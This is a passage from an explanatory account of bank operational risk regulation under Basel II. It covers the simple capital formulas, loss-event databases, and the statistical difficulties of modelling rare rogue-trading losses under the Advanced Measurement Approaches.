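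He concluded that if the authorities wanted higher capital ratios, they should say so and add a simple percentage "without all the bureaucratic paraphernalia", and that they should regulate pay if they wanted less fraud. His point about pay relied on a 1998 article by Instefjord, Perraudin and Jackson on securities fraud. In their models, heavier fines on dealers lead managers to monitor the dealers less, so the amount of fraud stays the same. They recommended rewarding managers who discover weak controls, and not tying managers' pay too closely to the profits their dealers report. This advice would have been relevant at Barings, where Leeson's false profits inflated the results on which bonuses depended.

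Goodhart also feared that the charge could make things worse, since a bank that must hold more capital has to earn more to maintain its return on capital, and may take risks or mislead customers to do so. The effect is probably small. If a bank with an income of 6 has to hold 0.9 more capital, and each unit costs an extra 0.1 a year, the charge costs the bank 0.09 a year, or 1.5% of its income.

### Insurance, controls and hostile bankers

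According to Power, a 2002 article by Calomiris and Herring on investment management companies argued that the Committee relied too much on a capital cushion when insurance and internal controls could provide much of the protection. Some banks agreed and said that capital should cover only the risk left over after insurance.

The Committee gave some credit for insurance, but only in the advanced approaches. Power explains that supervisors thought the insurance market was itself short of capital, and that one very large claim might end the supply of cover. Goodhart, who opposed the charge, was no more hopeful about insurance. Aon and Swiss Re had developed a policy for banks that covered damage to buildings, failed systems, disputes with customers and fraud by outsiders, but he noted that it did not cover fraud by the bank's own staff. An insurer would also need to know how well a bank was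 managed to set the right premium, and a fully insured bank would have less reason to look for rogue traders like Leeson. Insurance was therefore least useful against rogue trading, the kind of loss that had made operational risk famous. Controls are a stronger alternative to capital than insurance is. The Committee never disputed their importance, but it disagreed with critics over whether banks should also face a capital requirement.

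Bankers were often hostile. Hull quotes the chief executive of a large international bank who called the charge "the dopiest thing I have ever seen". Supervisors answered with their list of large losses, which shows that such losses were neither rare across the industry nor confined to trading. The list cannot show that a capital charge would have prevented any of them. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm, complained in its comment letter that banks had obeyed the 1988 rules "merely by obligation" and ignored the results in their business decisions. It warned that banks might treat the operational risk charge the same way.

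### Two attitudes to numbers

Arthur Andersen's warning raises the question of what the capital figure was for. Power distinguishes two answers among practitioners, which he calls calculative idealism and calculative pragmatism. Idealists think the figure should represent the true cost of a risk, based on good data about how often losses occur, so they see operational risk as no different in principle from market risk. Pragmatists use the figure to get managers' attention, not to represent reality, and think risk is controlled mainly through audit, supervision and well-designed processes.

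The two views differ when a bank compares its businesses by their return on capital. Suppose a trading desk earns 1 a year on capital of 4, a return of 25%, and the mortgage business earns 0.6 on capital of 2, or 30%. The bank then assigns the trading desk another 1 of capital for operational risk, which lowers the desk's return to 20%. An idealist wants to know whether 1 is the right amount, because an error would lead the bank to expand or shrink the wrong business. A pragmatist is content if the lower return makes the head of trading ask why the desk needs so much capital and how to reduce it.

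Several banks had tried pragmatic approaches. Bankers Trust in New York scored its activities on their inherent risk, controls and past losses, and allocated capital accordingly. The Australian bank ANZ used a similar scorecard. Power quotes one practitioner who went further and suggested that relying on a single number might itself be an operational risk. In February 2001, the risk officer of Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt that December, had published an article titled "Aiming for a Single Metric".

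Power stresses that few people are pure idealists or pure pragmatists, and that Basel II contains both views. Pillar 1 leans towards the idealists, especially in the advanced approaches, and Pillar 2 towards the pragmatists. Both groups distrusted the supervisors' discretion, including the gamma factor that the Committee later dropped. Many outsiders doubted that the idealists could succeed. In *The complete history of operational risk regulation (abridged)*, Haas remembers asking a consultant about models for operational risk at a seminar in 2001 and being told "Hahaha, that can never be done".

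### The two simple formulas

Under the final text of June 2004, a bank without its own model could use either of two formulas. Both start from gross income, which is income before running costs.

Under the Basic Indicator Approach:

charge = 15% × average annual gross income over the last three years

The average excludes any year in which gross income was zero or negative. The 15% rate is half the 30% that the Committee suggested in January 2001. Cutting the target from 20% to 12% would by itself have lowered the rate only to 18%.

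Under the Standardised Approach, the bank divides its gross income among eight business lines:

charge = three-year average of the sum over all lines of (rate for the line × gross income of the line)

The rate is 18% for corporate finance, trading and sales, and payment and settlement. It is 15% for commercial banking and for agency services such as custody, and 12% for retail banking, asset management and retail brokerage. In 2001 the Committee planned to use a different measure for some lines, such as the value of funds under management, but the final version uses gross income for all of them.

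The bank from the earlier example has 200 of assets, 100 of risk-weighted assets and 10 of capital. Suppose its gross income was 5, 6 and 7 in the last three years, an average of 6. The basic charge is 15% of 6, or 0.9. The table gives the standardised charge, with the average income split among the bank's three businesses.

| Business line | Average gross income | Rate | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
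| Retail banking | 3 | 12% | 0.36 |
| Commercial banking | 2 | 15% | 0.30 |
| Trading and sales | 1 | 18% | 0.18 |
| Whole bank | 6 | | 0.84 |

The basic charge, converted the same way as the market risk charge, adds 11.25 to the bank's risk-weighted assets. If the bank's credit risk weights stay the same, its capital ratio falls from 10% to about 9%, and its minimum capital rises from 8 to 8.9.

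Suppose the bank lets its traders settle their own trades, as Barings did in Singapore, and then hires independent clerks to do the job. The clerks' salaries are a running cost, which is not deducted from gross income, so the charge stays at 0.9 under one formula and 0.84 under the other. The bank could lower the standardised charge by moving business from trading to retail banking, but it could not lower either charge by controlling its traders better.

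A concealed loss can temporarily increase the charge. If a rogue trader reports false profits of 1 a year for three years, average trading income doubles from 1 to 2. The basic charge rises to 1.05 and the standardised charge to 1.02. The bank holds slightly more capital because it appears more profitable, but the increase is small compared with the hidden loss of 3.

The Committee knew the formulas were blunt. It called gross income a proxy and accepted that the basic method would respond only to a limited extent to each bank's circumstances. Power reports that it hesitated to build scores for internal controls into the charge because the scores might not be objective. Banks with good controls would benefit in later years, when they had fewer losses, but only if they used an advanced approach that took their losses into account.

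Controls did affect which formula a bank could use. Any bank could use the basic one, but the conditions set out in 2001 allowed a bank to use the standardised one only if it had independent risk control and audit, actively involved directors, and had begun recording losses by business line. Meeting these conditions did not always lower a bank's charge. If the example bank's income were 1 from retail banking, 2 from commercial banking and 3 from trading, its standardised charge would be 0.96, while its basic charge would still be 0.9. If its supervisor refused it the standardised method because of poor controls, the bank would need less capital, unless the supervisor used Pillar 2 to demand more.

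## Loss-event databases, 2002 to the present

An advanced approach had to take account of a bank's own losses, which the two simple formulas did not. A bank could hardly estimate how often its staff defrauded it without a list of past cases, and few banks kept one in a form that anyone else could use. The Basel Committee acknowledged in a working paper that the industry had no standard for collecting loss data, and thought its proposed capital charge had been important in prompting banks to start collecting it.

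### What a loss record holds

A loss event is one recorded operational loss. The Basel Committee's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009) lists the information supervisors wanted about each event: a reference number, the dates of occurrence, discovery and impact, the business line, the event type, the gross loss and any recoveries, with insurance payments shown separately. For the example bank's concealed position, the record would show a gross loss of 3 and no recovery. If the trader hid the position for two years, the date of occurrence would be two years before the date of discovery, and the bank's list would have had no entry for the loss until it was discovered.

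The business line is one of the eight in the Standardised Approach. The event type describes the cause of the loss, and Basel II defines seven types. The table gives an example of each type and the type's share of the losses of €20,000 or more that 119 banks reported in 2008.

| Event type | Example | Share of number | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | A trader hides a losing position | 4.2% | 6.1% |
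| External fraud | A criminal uses stolen card details | 26.3% | 8.0% |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | An employee sues for discrimination | 17.5% | 6.0% |
| Clients, products and business practices | A bank sells customers an unsuitable product | 18.2% | 52.4% |
| Damage to physical assets | A fire destroys a branch | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Business disruption and system failures | A payment system breaks down | 2.0% | 1.2% |
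| Execution, delivery and process management | A clerk pays the wrong account | 30.6% | 24.9% |

Rogue trading belongs under internal fraud. Basel II divides that type into "theft and fraud" and "unauthorised activity", such as trades an employee deliberately leaves unreported. Leeson's hidden futures trades were unauthorised activity. Iguchi's scheme at Daiwa fits both headings because he concealed trading losses and sold securities out of custody to cover them.

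Insurance rarely covers such losses. More than half the banks in the 2008 exercise had recovered nothing from insurers for internal fraud, which supports Goodhart's doubts about insurance against dishonest staff.

Most banks set a threshold below which staff need not record a loss. In 2008 all 18 Japanese banks used thresholds below €1,000, most North American banks used one between €5,000 and €10,000, and three European banks used one of €20,000 or more. To compare banks, the Basel Committee based many of its tables on losses of at least €20,000, which made up 1.6% of the events but 90% of the money lost.

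### Frauds that look like bad trades or bad loans

Frauds are sometimes recorded as other kinds of loss. The money that London sent to Barings' Singapore office looked like loans to clients, so its disappearance might at first have seemed to be a credit loss. To the futures exchange, it could have looked like a market loss. Nobody could classify it as internal fraud without knowing what Leeson had hidden.

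The Basel definition classifies losses by cause, which in principle settles the trading case. Lending is less clear. When banks described the severe losses they could imagine, loan fraud was common in five business lines, although the Basel Committee would generally have expected banks to treat it as credit risk. The Committee suspected that definitions differed between regions. Managers also have some discretion over classification, and Power expected that departments with a reason to hide an operational loss might present it as a credit or market problem.

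### The Basel Committee's collections

The Basel Committee asked banks for loss data in 2001, 2002 and 2008. The 2001 request covered losses from 1998 to 2000. Thirty banks reported €2.6 billion in losses, according to American Banker's *In Survey, Basel Tries to Quantify Operational Risk*. Trading and sales accounted for less than 5% of the loss events and 19.1% of the amount lost.

The next round, described in the Basel Committee's *The 2002 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2003), collected individual losses from 2001 at 89 banks to help the Committee design the advanced approaches. Roy-Larentry and Rivière (2003), two consultants at PricewaterhouseCoopers, counted 47,269 losses, or 531 per bank, compared with 5,265 losses from 27 banks, or 195 per bank, for 2000.

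In 2008, 121 banks from 17 countries took part in the Basel Committee's loss data collection exercise, and 119 of them supplied 10.6 million losses worth €59.6 billion, mostly from 2005 to 2007. Internal fraud above the €20,000 cut-off cost them about €600 million a year. In trading and sales, internal fraud made up only 1% of losses by number but 11% by value. The 119 banks had about 32 such cases a year, with an average loss of €4.5 million, compared with €0.2 million for internal fraud in retail banking.

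Even those figures leave out the kind of loss that made rogue trading famous. Société Générale, a French bank, disclosed in January 2008 that a trader's concealed positions had cost it €4.9 billion. All the banks in the exercise together lost that much to internal fraud over eight years.

The shares also depend heavily on the years a survey covers. Damage to physical assets made up 29% of the money lost in the 2002 exercise, which included the attacks of 11 September 2001, and 1% in 2008. Corporate finance's share rose from 2% to 28%, probably because of a few very large cases. In 2008 the 20 largest losses made up 29.5% of the total value, so adding or omitting a few losses could have changed any of these percentages.

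### Consortium and press databases

Banks were also pooling loss data independently of the supervisors. Thirlwell (2003), in *Response to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision Consultation Paper (CP3)*, described the British Bankers' Association database, of which he was founding chairman. It had collected loss data from some 30 international banks for more than three years.

The largest group of this kind is now ORX, a non-profit association that financial firms founded in 2002 and own. *ORX report rounds up loss events for members* describes its first report, which covered 63,554 events at 36 members over five years, with losses of €21.8 billion. ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data* (2026) reports that its database held 1,292,110 events and €674 billion of gross losses, an average of about €520,000 per event. The 79 banks in that report lost less in 2025 than in any of the previous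 five years, though the severity of technology and infrastructure failures nearly tripled.

Other databases collect losses that have become public. The insurance company Aon had one with 12,000 events at 2,000 financial firms over ten years, according to *Op Risk database reveals fraud costs*. ORX runs a similar service, ORX News, whose researchers look for such losses around the world, according to ORX's *External fraud*. The top entry in its list for July 2026 was $695.6 million in bank loans that directors of the company Zentoshin had obtained with false statements (ORX, 2026). A lender that followed the Basel rules would probably count much of that as a credit loss, so the event might appear in the press database but not in the bank's own operational records.

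### What the databases distort

Banks record only losses above a minimum size, and differences in these thresholds distort comparisons between them. Losses under €20,000 made up about 75% of the money lost at the typical Japanese bank, compared with 8% at the typical North American bank. The Basel Committee attributed part of this gap to the lower Japanese thresholds. A list that starts at €10,000 overstates the average loss and understates how often losses occur, so a statistical model has to correct for the missing losses.

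In 2001 the Basel Committee wrote that the loss databases sold by consultants were biased towards larger losses, public cases and countries whose rules encouraged disclosure. The data it had received directly from banks had the opposite bias, towards small amounts, and came from a small sample, often over a short period. The Committee concluded that any analysis of how risky each business line was would be "very subjective".

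A Basel study had found that 98% of fraud losses were below $1 million, whereas Aon's data suggested much larger sums. Aon, which also sold insurance against operational losses, saw the difference as evidence that banks were hiding fraud, and *Op Risk database reveals fraud costs* mentions that banks seemed unwilling to disclose frauds even privately to each other. Banks may well have been hiding fraud, but Aon's figures are weak evidence for it. Small frauds rarely become public, so a database of publicly known cases would contain mostly large ones even if banks were completely open with supervisors.

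It is difficult to apply one bank's losses to another bank of a different size. A larger bank has more staff and more transactions, and so more losses, but a bank's assets are only a rough guide even to its ordinary losses. In 2008 the typical bank had 0.82 losses of €20,000 or more a year per billion euros of assets, and the middle half of the banks ranged from 0.36 to 1.66.

Adjusting losses for bank size may not help at all in predicting rogue trading losses. Scaling up the Barings loss in proportion to capital would have predicted a loss of about $20 billion at Daiwa, which lost $1.1 billion. In each case the loss was limited by how long one trader could go on finding cash or securities, and a bank's size is a poor guide to that.

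### Thin data and the incentive not to report

These faults are more serious because they extend beyond the small, frequent losses. Power argued that the data were thinnest for rare, severe events, where banks most needed them. Goodhart agreed that the rarity of such events made it hard to estimate either their probability or their cost, and described the result as a complex procedure built on a "notably shaky and fragile" database. The 2008 exercise supports their view, since only 374 of about ten million losses reached €10 million, and the typical bank had none that large.

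Power added that organisations tend to collect the data their existing systems can supply. Banks had long recorded card fraud and payment errors, so they filled their databases with these. External fraud's share of losses fell from 44% in the 2002 exercise to 26% in 2008. The Committee thought one reason was that banks had been recording external fraud before they set up programmes for other types of loss.

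Power also objected that staff have a reason not to report a loss if it raises their department's capital charge. If reporting a loss added 0.5 to the trading desk's capital of 4 in the earlier example, the desk's return would fall from 25% to about 22%, and its head's bonus might fall too. Conversely, Power noted, in-house lawyers and personnel specialists might gladly report near misses because these enhance their own role, and a department might overstate its losses to obtain more resources.

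The evidence on reporting is better than Power's argument would suggest. American Banker's *Risk Study* reports that 23 large banks recorded 2,079 losses above $10,000 for 1999, 7,709 for 2001 and 16,080 for 2003. Fraud and error can hardly have increased nearly eightfold in four years, so most of the rise must have come from better recording, which means that the early data missed most of the losses. Recording improved while banks knew that a capital charge was coming.

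In 2008, banks that used or were preparing to use an advanced approach reported 0.82 losses of €1 million or more a year per billion euros of income, compared with 0.29 at other banks. They reported more even though they had the strongest reason to hide losses, since their capital charge would depend partly on them. The Basel Committee thought the difference might reflect these banks' size and complexity, and that supervisors had approved most of them after a thorough review, which would have tested how they collected data. The incentive to under-report was therefore probably not strong enough to outweigh supervision, at least for losses that the banks had already discovered.

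Supervisory checks are much weaker against losses nobody has found. If a bank that usually reports 300 losses a year reports only 100, its supervisor can ask why. But a bank with no rogue trader and a bank with an undiscovered one both report no rogue trading. As far as its head office knew, Barings had no rogue trading to report in any year until 1995. The incentive to underreport also has the most effect on minor incidents, such as a breached trading limit or an odd entry in an error account, which cost the bank little and are easy to leave out. Reports of these incidents might expose a trader early.

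The most obvious remedy for thin data is to pool loss records across banks. At the earlier rate of one large concealed position per bank every fifty years, 79 banks with ten years of records each should have about 16 cases between them, while a single bank would probably have none. The Basel Committee considered sharing necessary for a full assessment. Power objected that a bank relying on other banks' losses no longer measures its own risk, as the advanced approaches were meant to do. The industry might be able to estimate from the 16 cases roughly how often such losses occur. But the example bank could not use them to work out how much safer it became when it hired independent clerks unless the records also described each bank's controls, and loss records often contain little about causes.

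The other remedy is scenario analysis, in which experts estimate how often a severe loss could happen and how large it could be. In 2008, 65 banks submitted scenarios, which made up about 94% of the data points above €10 million at the typical bank. Banks using the advanced approaches estimated about 640 losses above €1 million a year per trillion euros of income, broadly in line with the 816 recorded. The typical bank had no losses of its own above €10 million to compare with its scenarios.

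The most common internal fraud scenario was unauthorised trading, with estimated losses from €1 million to €1.2 billion. Banks had until the end of June 2008 to submit their figures, five months after Société Générale disclosed a loss four times the largest estimate. Many of the banks were much smaller than Société Générale, but the gap suggests that experts are not much better than databases at judging the worst case.

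### Other uses

Loss data were never collected only to set capital. ORX offers its figures to banks for preparing board reports, reviewing scenarios and comparing their losses with those of rivals, and the 2008 exercise gave supervisors a similar basis for comparing banks. A risk manager can see, for example, that the bank has twice as many payment errors as others of its size and ask why. Power thought the effort had drawn attention to losses that are individually modest but add up, such as card fraud and fines for mis-selling. Data on these losses are plentiful, and a bank can check within a year or two whether a new control has worked.

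Researchers have used the data to study which banks lose most and why, but for a long time there was little formal modelling of internal fraud. *An internal fraud model for operational losses in retail banking* (2020) presents what its authors believed to be the first quantitative model of internal fraud in the financial sector. They suggest using the model to test different ways of combining data from a consortium.

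## Modelling rare losses: the Advanced Measurement Approaches, 2004 to 2016

Under the Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA), Basel II let banks use their own loss records to estimate the worst year in a thousand, though few banks had a large fraud in those records. A bank taking this option used its own model instead of one of the two simple formulas. The AMA was the only option under which better controls could directly lower the charge, and it lasted until the Basel Committee moved to withdraw it in 2016.

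American regulators required banks with more than $250 billion of assets or $10 billion of foreign exposure to use the AMA, as Opdyke notes in *Estimating Operational Risk Capital with Greater Accuracy, Precision, and Robustness* (2014). By 2013, major banks in most parts of the world had received approval to use it, according to Shevchenko and Peters. The major Australian banks held A$1.8 billion to A$2.5 billion against operational risk in 2012, or 8% to 10% of their total capital.

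### What the rules required

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2019), which restates the Basel II text, gives the conditions for using these approaches. A bank needed its supervisor's approval, an independent operational risk department and regular reports to the board. Managers had to use the model in running the bank as well as for the regulator, and the bank had to allocate the resulting capital to its business lines in a way that rewarded better management.

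The Committee let banks choose their statistical method but required the capital to cover a year's operational losses with 99.9% confidence, so that losses would exceed it in one year out of a thousand. Statisticians call such a figure a quantile, the level below which a given share of outcomes falls. A bank could test its market risk model against about 250 trading days a year, but no bank had a thousand years of fraud records against which to test its operational risk model.

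Every model had to use four inputs:

- the bank's own losses over at least five years, or three when it first adopted the AMA;
- losses at other banks, with information on their size and causes;
- scenario analysis, the experts' estimates of severe losses;
- factors describing the bank's business and its internal controls.

The bank chose how much weight to give each input, as long as it could explain and verify the choice. The Committee accepted that scenarios and control factors might dominate where a business had few recorded losses and a heavy tail, meaning that very large losses were not much rarer than large ones.

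Insurance could reduce the total charge by at most 20%, so a bank with a charge of 0.9 could reduce it by no more than 0.18. The insurer had to be independent and highly rated, and had to give at least 90 days' notice before cancelling the policy. The policies Goodhart had described did not cover fraud by staff.

### From single losses to a capital figure

Most banks met the standard with the loss distribution approach, which insurers had long used for claims. A bank first divides its losses into risk cells, often one for each combination of business line and event type. The eight lines and seven types in Basel II make 56 cells, including one for internal fraud in trading and sales.

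The bank estimates frequency and severity separately for each cell. *Analytic Loss Distributional Approach Models for Operational Risk* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2011) explains that the two are kept apart because a growing bank suffers more losses but not necessarily larger ones, whereas inflation makes each loss larger without adding to the number. Banks typically model frequency with the Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a steady average rate. They can model severity with many distributions, including the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, and the heavier-tailed Pareto.

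A computer then combines the two by drawing a number of losses for a simulated year, drawing a size for each loss and adding them up. After a million such years it sorts the totals, and the thousandth largest is the 99.9% quantile. For rare frauds, most simulated years have no losses. If a cell averages 0.05 losses a year, about 95% of the years have none.

Finally, the bank adds up the quantiles of all its cells. This amounts to assuming that the cells have their worst years together, which Opdyke calls unrealistic. A bank could assume weaker correlations if it convinced its supervisor that its estimates of them were sound, and Opdyke regards the resulting saving in capital as a major reason why banks outside the United States adopted the method.

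### A worked example for rogue trading

Suppose a large bank loses more than €50 million to a rogue trader 0.05 times a year, or once in twenty years, and that the size of these losses follows a Pareto distribution. In that distribution, the chance that a loss exceeds x million euros is

(50 / x)^a, for any x above 50

where a is the tail index. If a is 1, doubling the size halves the chance. If a is smaller, the chance falls more slowly and the tail is heavier.

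A year with a very large total almost always contains one enormous loss, not several moderate ones. The chance that the year's total exceeds x is therefore close to the average number of losses multiplied by the chance that any one of them exceeds x:

0.05 × (50 / x)^a

The capital is the x that makes this chance 0.001. Dividing both sides by 0.001 and rearranging gives (x / 50)^a = 0.05 / 0.001 = 50, so

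capital = 50 million × 50^(1/a)

The first 50 is the threshold in millions of euros. The second is the loss frequency divided by the permitted frequency of one year in a thousand, and the two numbers match only by coincidence. Horbenko, Ruckdeschel and Bae (2010), in *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk*, credit this "single-loss approximation" to Böcker and Klüppelberg. The approximation holds for the heavy-tailed distributions that banks commonly use and improves at more extreme quantiles. It neglects most of the effect of years with two or more large losses, but here that changes the answer by only about 1%.

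| Tail index a | Share of these losses above €1 billion | Average loss | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.1% | €150 million | €0.68 billion |
| 1 | 5% | infinite | €2.5 billion |
| 0.8 | 9.1% | infinite | €6.6 billion |

The capital is about ten times higher in the last row than in the first, although the frequency of losses is the same.

### When the average loss is infinite

In two rows of the table, the losses have no finite average. If a is 1, half of the losses above €50 million are below €100 million, a quarter are between €100 million and €200 million, and an eighth are between €200 million and €400 million. The bands continue without end, and each adds about €35 million to the average. The average of a growing list of such losses never settles, because sooner or later a new giant loss pushes it up again.

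*Infinite mean models and the LDA for operational risk* (Chavez-Demoulin, Embrechts and Neslehova, 2006) discussed the implications for the AMA of models in which the average loss is infinite, after statisticians had published analyses of real operational losses. According to Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024), the best-fitting models for many kinds of catastrophic loss have no finite average. Horbenko and colleagues write that data from individual banks suggest a finite average, while for data pooled across banks even the average may not exist. Pooling, the standard remedy for thin data, may therefore partly explain the extreme results.

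No bank can lose an infinite sum, and even a rogue trader eventually runs out of cash or securities, but nobody knows the maximum possible loss. A bank whose fitted loss distribution had an infinite mean could still calculate its capital, because the 99.9% quantile is finite for any tail index. However, it could no longer separate expected from unexpected losses. The AMA charge was the sum of the two, unless the bank could show that it already covered the expected part, and with an infinite mean the expected part alone is infinite.

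The rule for adding up cells can also fail when the average loss is infinite. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) emphasises that many results for finite-mean models can fail or even reverse. Suppose the bank has two independent trading units, each with 0.05 rogue trading losses a year. Together they have 0.1, so the second 50 in the formula becomes 100. With a tail index of 1.5, the two units together need €1.08 billion, less than the €1.36 billion sum of their separate figures. With a tail index of 0.8, they need €15.8 billion together, more than the €13.3 billion sum. Shevchenko and Peters warn that the sum is not always the more cautious figure.

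### How much data the estimate needs

The bank has to estimate the tail index from past losses. Suppose 40 similar banks pool ten years of records and find 20 rogue trading losses above €50 million, which matches the assumed rate of 0.05 per bank per year. The usual estimate of the tail index is the number of losses divided by the sum of ln(loss / €50 million). If the estimate is 1, the capital is €2.5 billion.

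The standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the truth, is roughly the estimate divided by the square root of the number of losses, or 0.22. Two standard errors either way give a tail index between 0.55 and 1.45, and capital between about €0.75 billion and €59 billion. The frequency is uncertain too, but varying it by two standard errors either way gives a much narrower range for capital, between €1.4 billion and €3.6 billion. Opdyke likewise says that severity affects capital far more than frequency does, typically by orders of magnitude.

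The range also extends much further above the estimate than below it. In *Quantifying Regulatory Capital for Operational Risk*, a response to the Basel II proposal, Embrechts, Furrer and Kaufmann point out that for heavy-tailed losses it is easier to find a lower limit for a high quantile than an upper one. Even this wide range is optimistic. The calculation assumes that losses are independent and that conditions do not change over time, but the same paper notes that large losses tend to cluster and that older losses are often missing from banks' databases.

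Shevchenko and Peters calculated how many losses a bank would need to estimate a high quantile directly from its records, without assuming any particular distribution. For losses drawn from one typical lognormal distribution, a bank would need 140,986 to estimate the 99.9% quantile of a single loss to within 10%. With 1,000 losses, the margin of error is larger than the quantile. The AMA required the quantile of a whole year's losses, which is harder to estimate. A bank with ten losses a year would need about a million of them, or 100,000 years of records.

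The same calculation for the rogue trading example, with a tail index of 1, shows that a bank would need about 19,600 losses above €50 million. A bank that trusts the Pareto formula can use all its losses to estimate the tail index, which reduces the number needed to about 6,100. At 0.05 such losses per bank per year, the 79 banks in ORX's latest report would take more than 1,500 years to collect 6,100.

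Cope, Mignola and colleagues (2009), in *Challenges and pitfalls in measuring operational risk from loss data*, examined whether the available internal and external data could meet the 99.9% standard. They judged many of the problems "insurmountable" and proposed changing the rules. Shannon, in *Cope chapter*, a thread on an exam-preparation forum, recalls their figures for the number of observations needed as about 277,500 for a Pareto distribution and 8,400 for the thin-tailed exponential distribution. Mignola later became chairman of ORX while heading operational risk at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. According to Central Banking's *Basel’s ‘99.9% standard’ for op risk is unreliable, says ORX chief*, he told a London conference that the standard was fundamentally flawed because one or a few very large losses tend to dominate the data. Bankers had an interest in attacking a demanding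 capital rule, but the arithmetic supports his and his colleagues' criticism that the estimate is imprecise.

A bank cannot escape the problem by choosing a better distribution, because the choice affects the estimate and the data rarely show which one is right. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large events, shows that under broad conditions losses above a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, a flexible relative of the one in the example. Degen, Embrechts and Lambrigger studied the g-and-h distribution, which some analysts had proposed for operational risk. They found that losses from it approach the Pareto form extremely slowly, so a bank that relied on the theory could get an inaccurate quantile even with a threshold that looked high.

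### What one new loss does to the capital

One more loss can greatly change an estimate based on 20. If one of the 40 banks reports a loss of €4.9 billion, the size of Société Générale's in 2008, the estimated tail index falls from 1 to 0.85 and the frequency rises slightly to 0.0525. Rogue trading capital then doubles from €2.5 billion to about €5.2 billion at every bank that uses the pooled data, even though controls at the other 39 banks have not changed.

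If the new fraud loss is €51 million instead, the capital requirement falls to about €2.2 billion, because one more loss near the threshold makes the estimated tail thinner. Horbenko and colleagues warn that, with the usual estimation method, a single very large or very small loss can change the capital considerably, even if it is irrelevant to future losses.

Errors in estimating the tail index also raise the average capital estimate. Suppose the true index is 1 and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2, so that it is right on average. The capital is then €6.6 billion or €1.3 billion, with an average of €4.0 billion instead of the correct €2.5 billion. Opdyke, who headed operational risk modelling at GE Capital, a finance company that regulators had designated as systemically important, showed the same effect in a simulation. He generated 1,000 sets of loss data from a model in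 which the true capital was $391 million. The resulting estimates averaged $640 million, with a standard deviation of more than $834 million. He proposed a corrected estimator that, in his tests, removed almost all of the bias and made the estimates more precise. GE Capital stood to gain from lower requirements, but anyone can repeat a simulation like this. The main difficulty remains, because an estimate that is right on average can still be far off at a particular bank.

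### The modellers' replies

Statisticians who worked on the AMA knew about these difficulties. Broadly, their remedies either limited the influence of single losses or used information from outside the loss data.

Horbenko and colleagues took the first route with robust statistics, which stay stable when a few observations do not fit the pattern. Their method limits the influence of an unusual loss without discarding it. They tested it on 500 publicly reported losses above $1.6 million in asset management. Every estimate implied an infinite average loss. The two robust methods they tested gave capital figures 28% and 48% higher than the usual method, so robust methods do not necessarily reduce the charge. They had not adjusted the data for inflation or for the size of each bank, so the figures are only illustrative. They also concede that nobody can be sure whether an extreme loss is a one-off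 or a sign of future losses. This is a serious limitation for rogue trading, where most of the evidence comes from a handful of exceptional losses.

Shevchenko and Peters took the second route and reviewed ways of combining data with expert opinion. The approach they develop most fully is Bayesian: the bank starts with an expert's estimate and revises it as loss data accumulate. In their example, an expert expects 0.5 losses a year and is two-thirds sure that the true rate is between 0.25 and 0.75. After one year without a loss the estimate falls to 0.44, and after a second to 0.39. Each estimate is a weighted average of the expert's figure and the observed rate, and the weight on the observed rate grows with time. In a simulation with a true rate of 0.6, the estimate moved more smoothly than one based on losses alone, and both were close to the true rate after about 12 years.

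The method is sensible for losses that happen every year or two, but its estimates for rogue trading adjust very slowly to new data. Suppose the expert expects 0.05 losses a year, with the same proportional uncertainty as the expert in the example. After ten years without a loss the estimate is 0.044, and the expert's original figure still has 87% of the weight. The authors extend the method to three sources, starting from industry data and adding the bank's own losses and its experts' opinions. They assume that the experts are unbiased on average, and note that perhaps only the regulator, who sees the whole market, could recognise a bias.

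Experts can have even more influence on the tail index. Shevchenko and Peters describe a simple rule that weights two estimates by their precision. If the tail index estimated from the pooled data is 1, with a standard error of 0.22, and the bank's experts say 1.4, with an error of 0.2, the combined estimate is 1.22 and the capital falls from €2.5 billion to €1.2 billion. A bank that wanted a lower charge would find it easier to recruit optimistic experts than to obtain different data.

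In scenario analysis, experts directly influence the capital charge. Shevchenko and Peters report that operational risk experts understand questions about how often a loss above some level might occur, though many managers know little statistics. Suppose the experts agree that the bank will lose more than €50 million to a rogue trader once in twenty years. They must also say how often it will lose more than €1 billion. If they answer once in 400 years, the Pareto formula gives a tail index of 1 and capital of €2.5 billion. An answer of once in 200 years raises the capital to €8.1 billion, and once in 1,000 years lowers it to €1 billion. It is hard to believe that anyone can tell these frequencies apart. The rules required banks to check scenarios against actual losses over time, but checking a 400-year estimate would take centuries.

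The replies make the capital figure steadier from quarter to quarter. A supervisor might reasonably prefer a documented judgement to a number that doubles because of a fraud at another bank. But the judgement then determines the figure, and the 99.9% is a claimed precision that nobody has tested.

### How far controls could move the figure

Better controls could affect the charge through the fourth input, control factors. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision wanted these factors to make capital respond to better or worse controls sooner than it would through losses alone. A bank had to justify each factor as a real cause of risk, quantify it where possible and explain how strongly it affected the estimate. It also had to account for changes that increased risk, such as more complex business. Independent reviewers and supervisors had to examine any adjustment, and the bank had to compare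 the outcome with actual losses over time.

In principle, better controls could reduce capital substantially. Suppose that a bank separates its traders from its settlement staff, as Barings did not, and that this halves the frequency of large rogue trading losses. At a tail index of 1, the capital falls by half, from €2.5 billion to €1.25 billion. At 1.5 it falls by 37%, and at 0.8 by 58%. If each euro of capital costs an extra €0.10 a year, as in the earlier example, the bank saves €125 million a year at a tail index of 1, enough to employ many more settlement staff. A control that exposed rogue traders earlier and so halved the size of every loss would also halve the capital, whatever the tail index.

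The bank would first have to show that the frequency had halved. The chance of a decade without a loss is 61% at 0.05 losses a year and 78% at 0.025, so such a decade is almost no evidence of the change. Pooled records would hardly help, since they often contain little about controls. The requirement to check control factors against actual losses was reasonable for card fraud or payment errors, but no bank could meet it for rogue trading within any manager's career.

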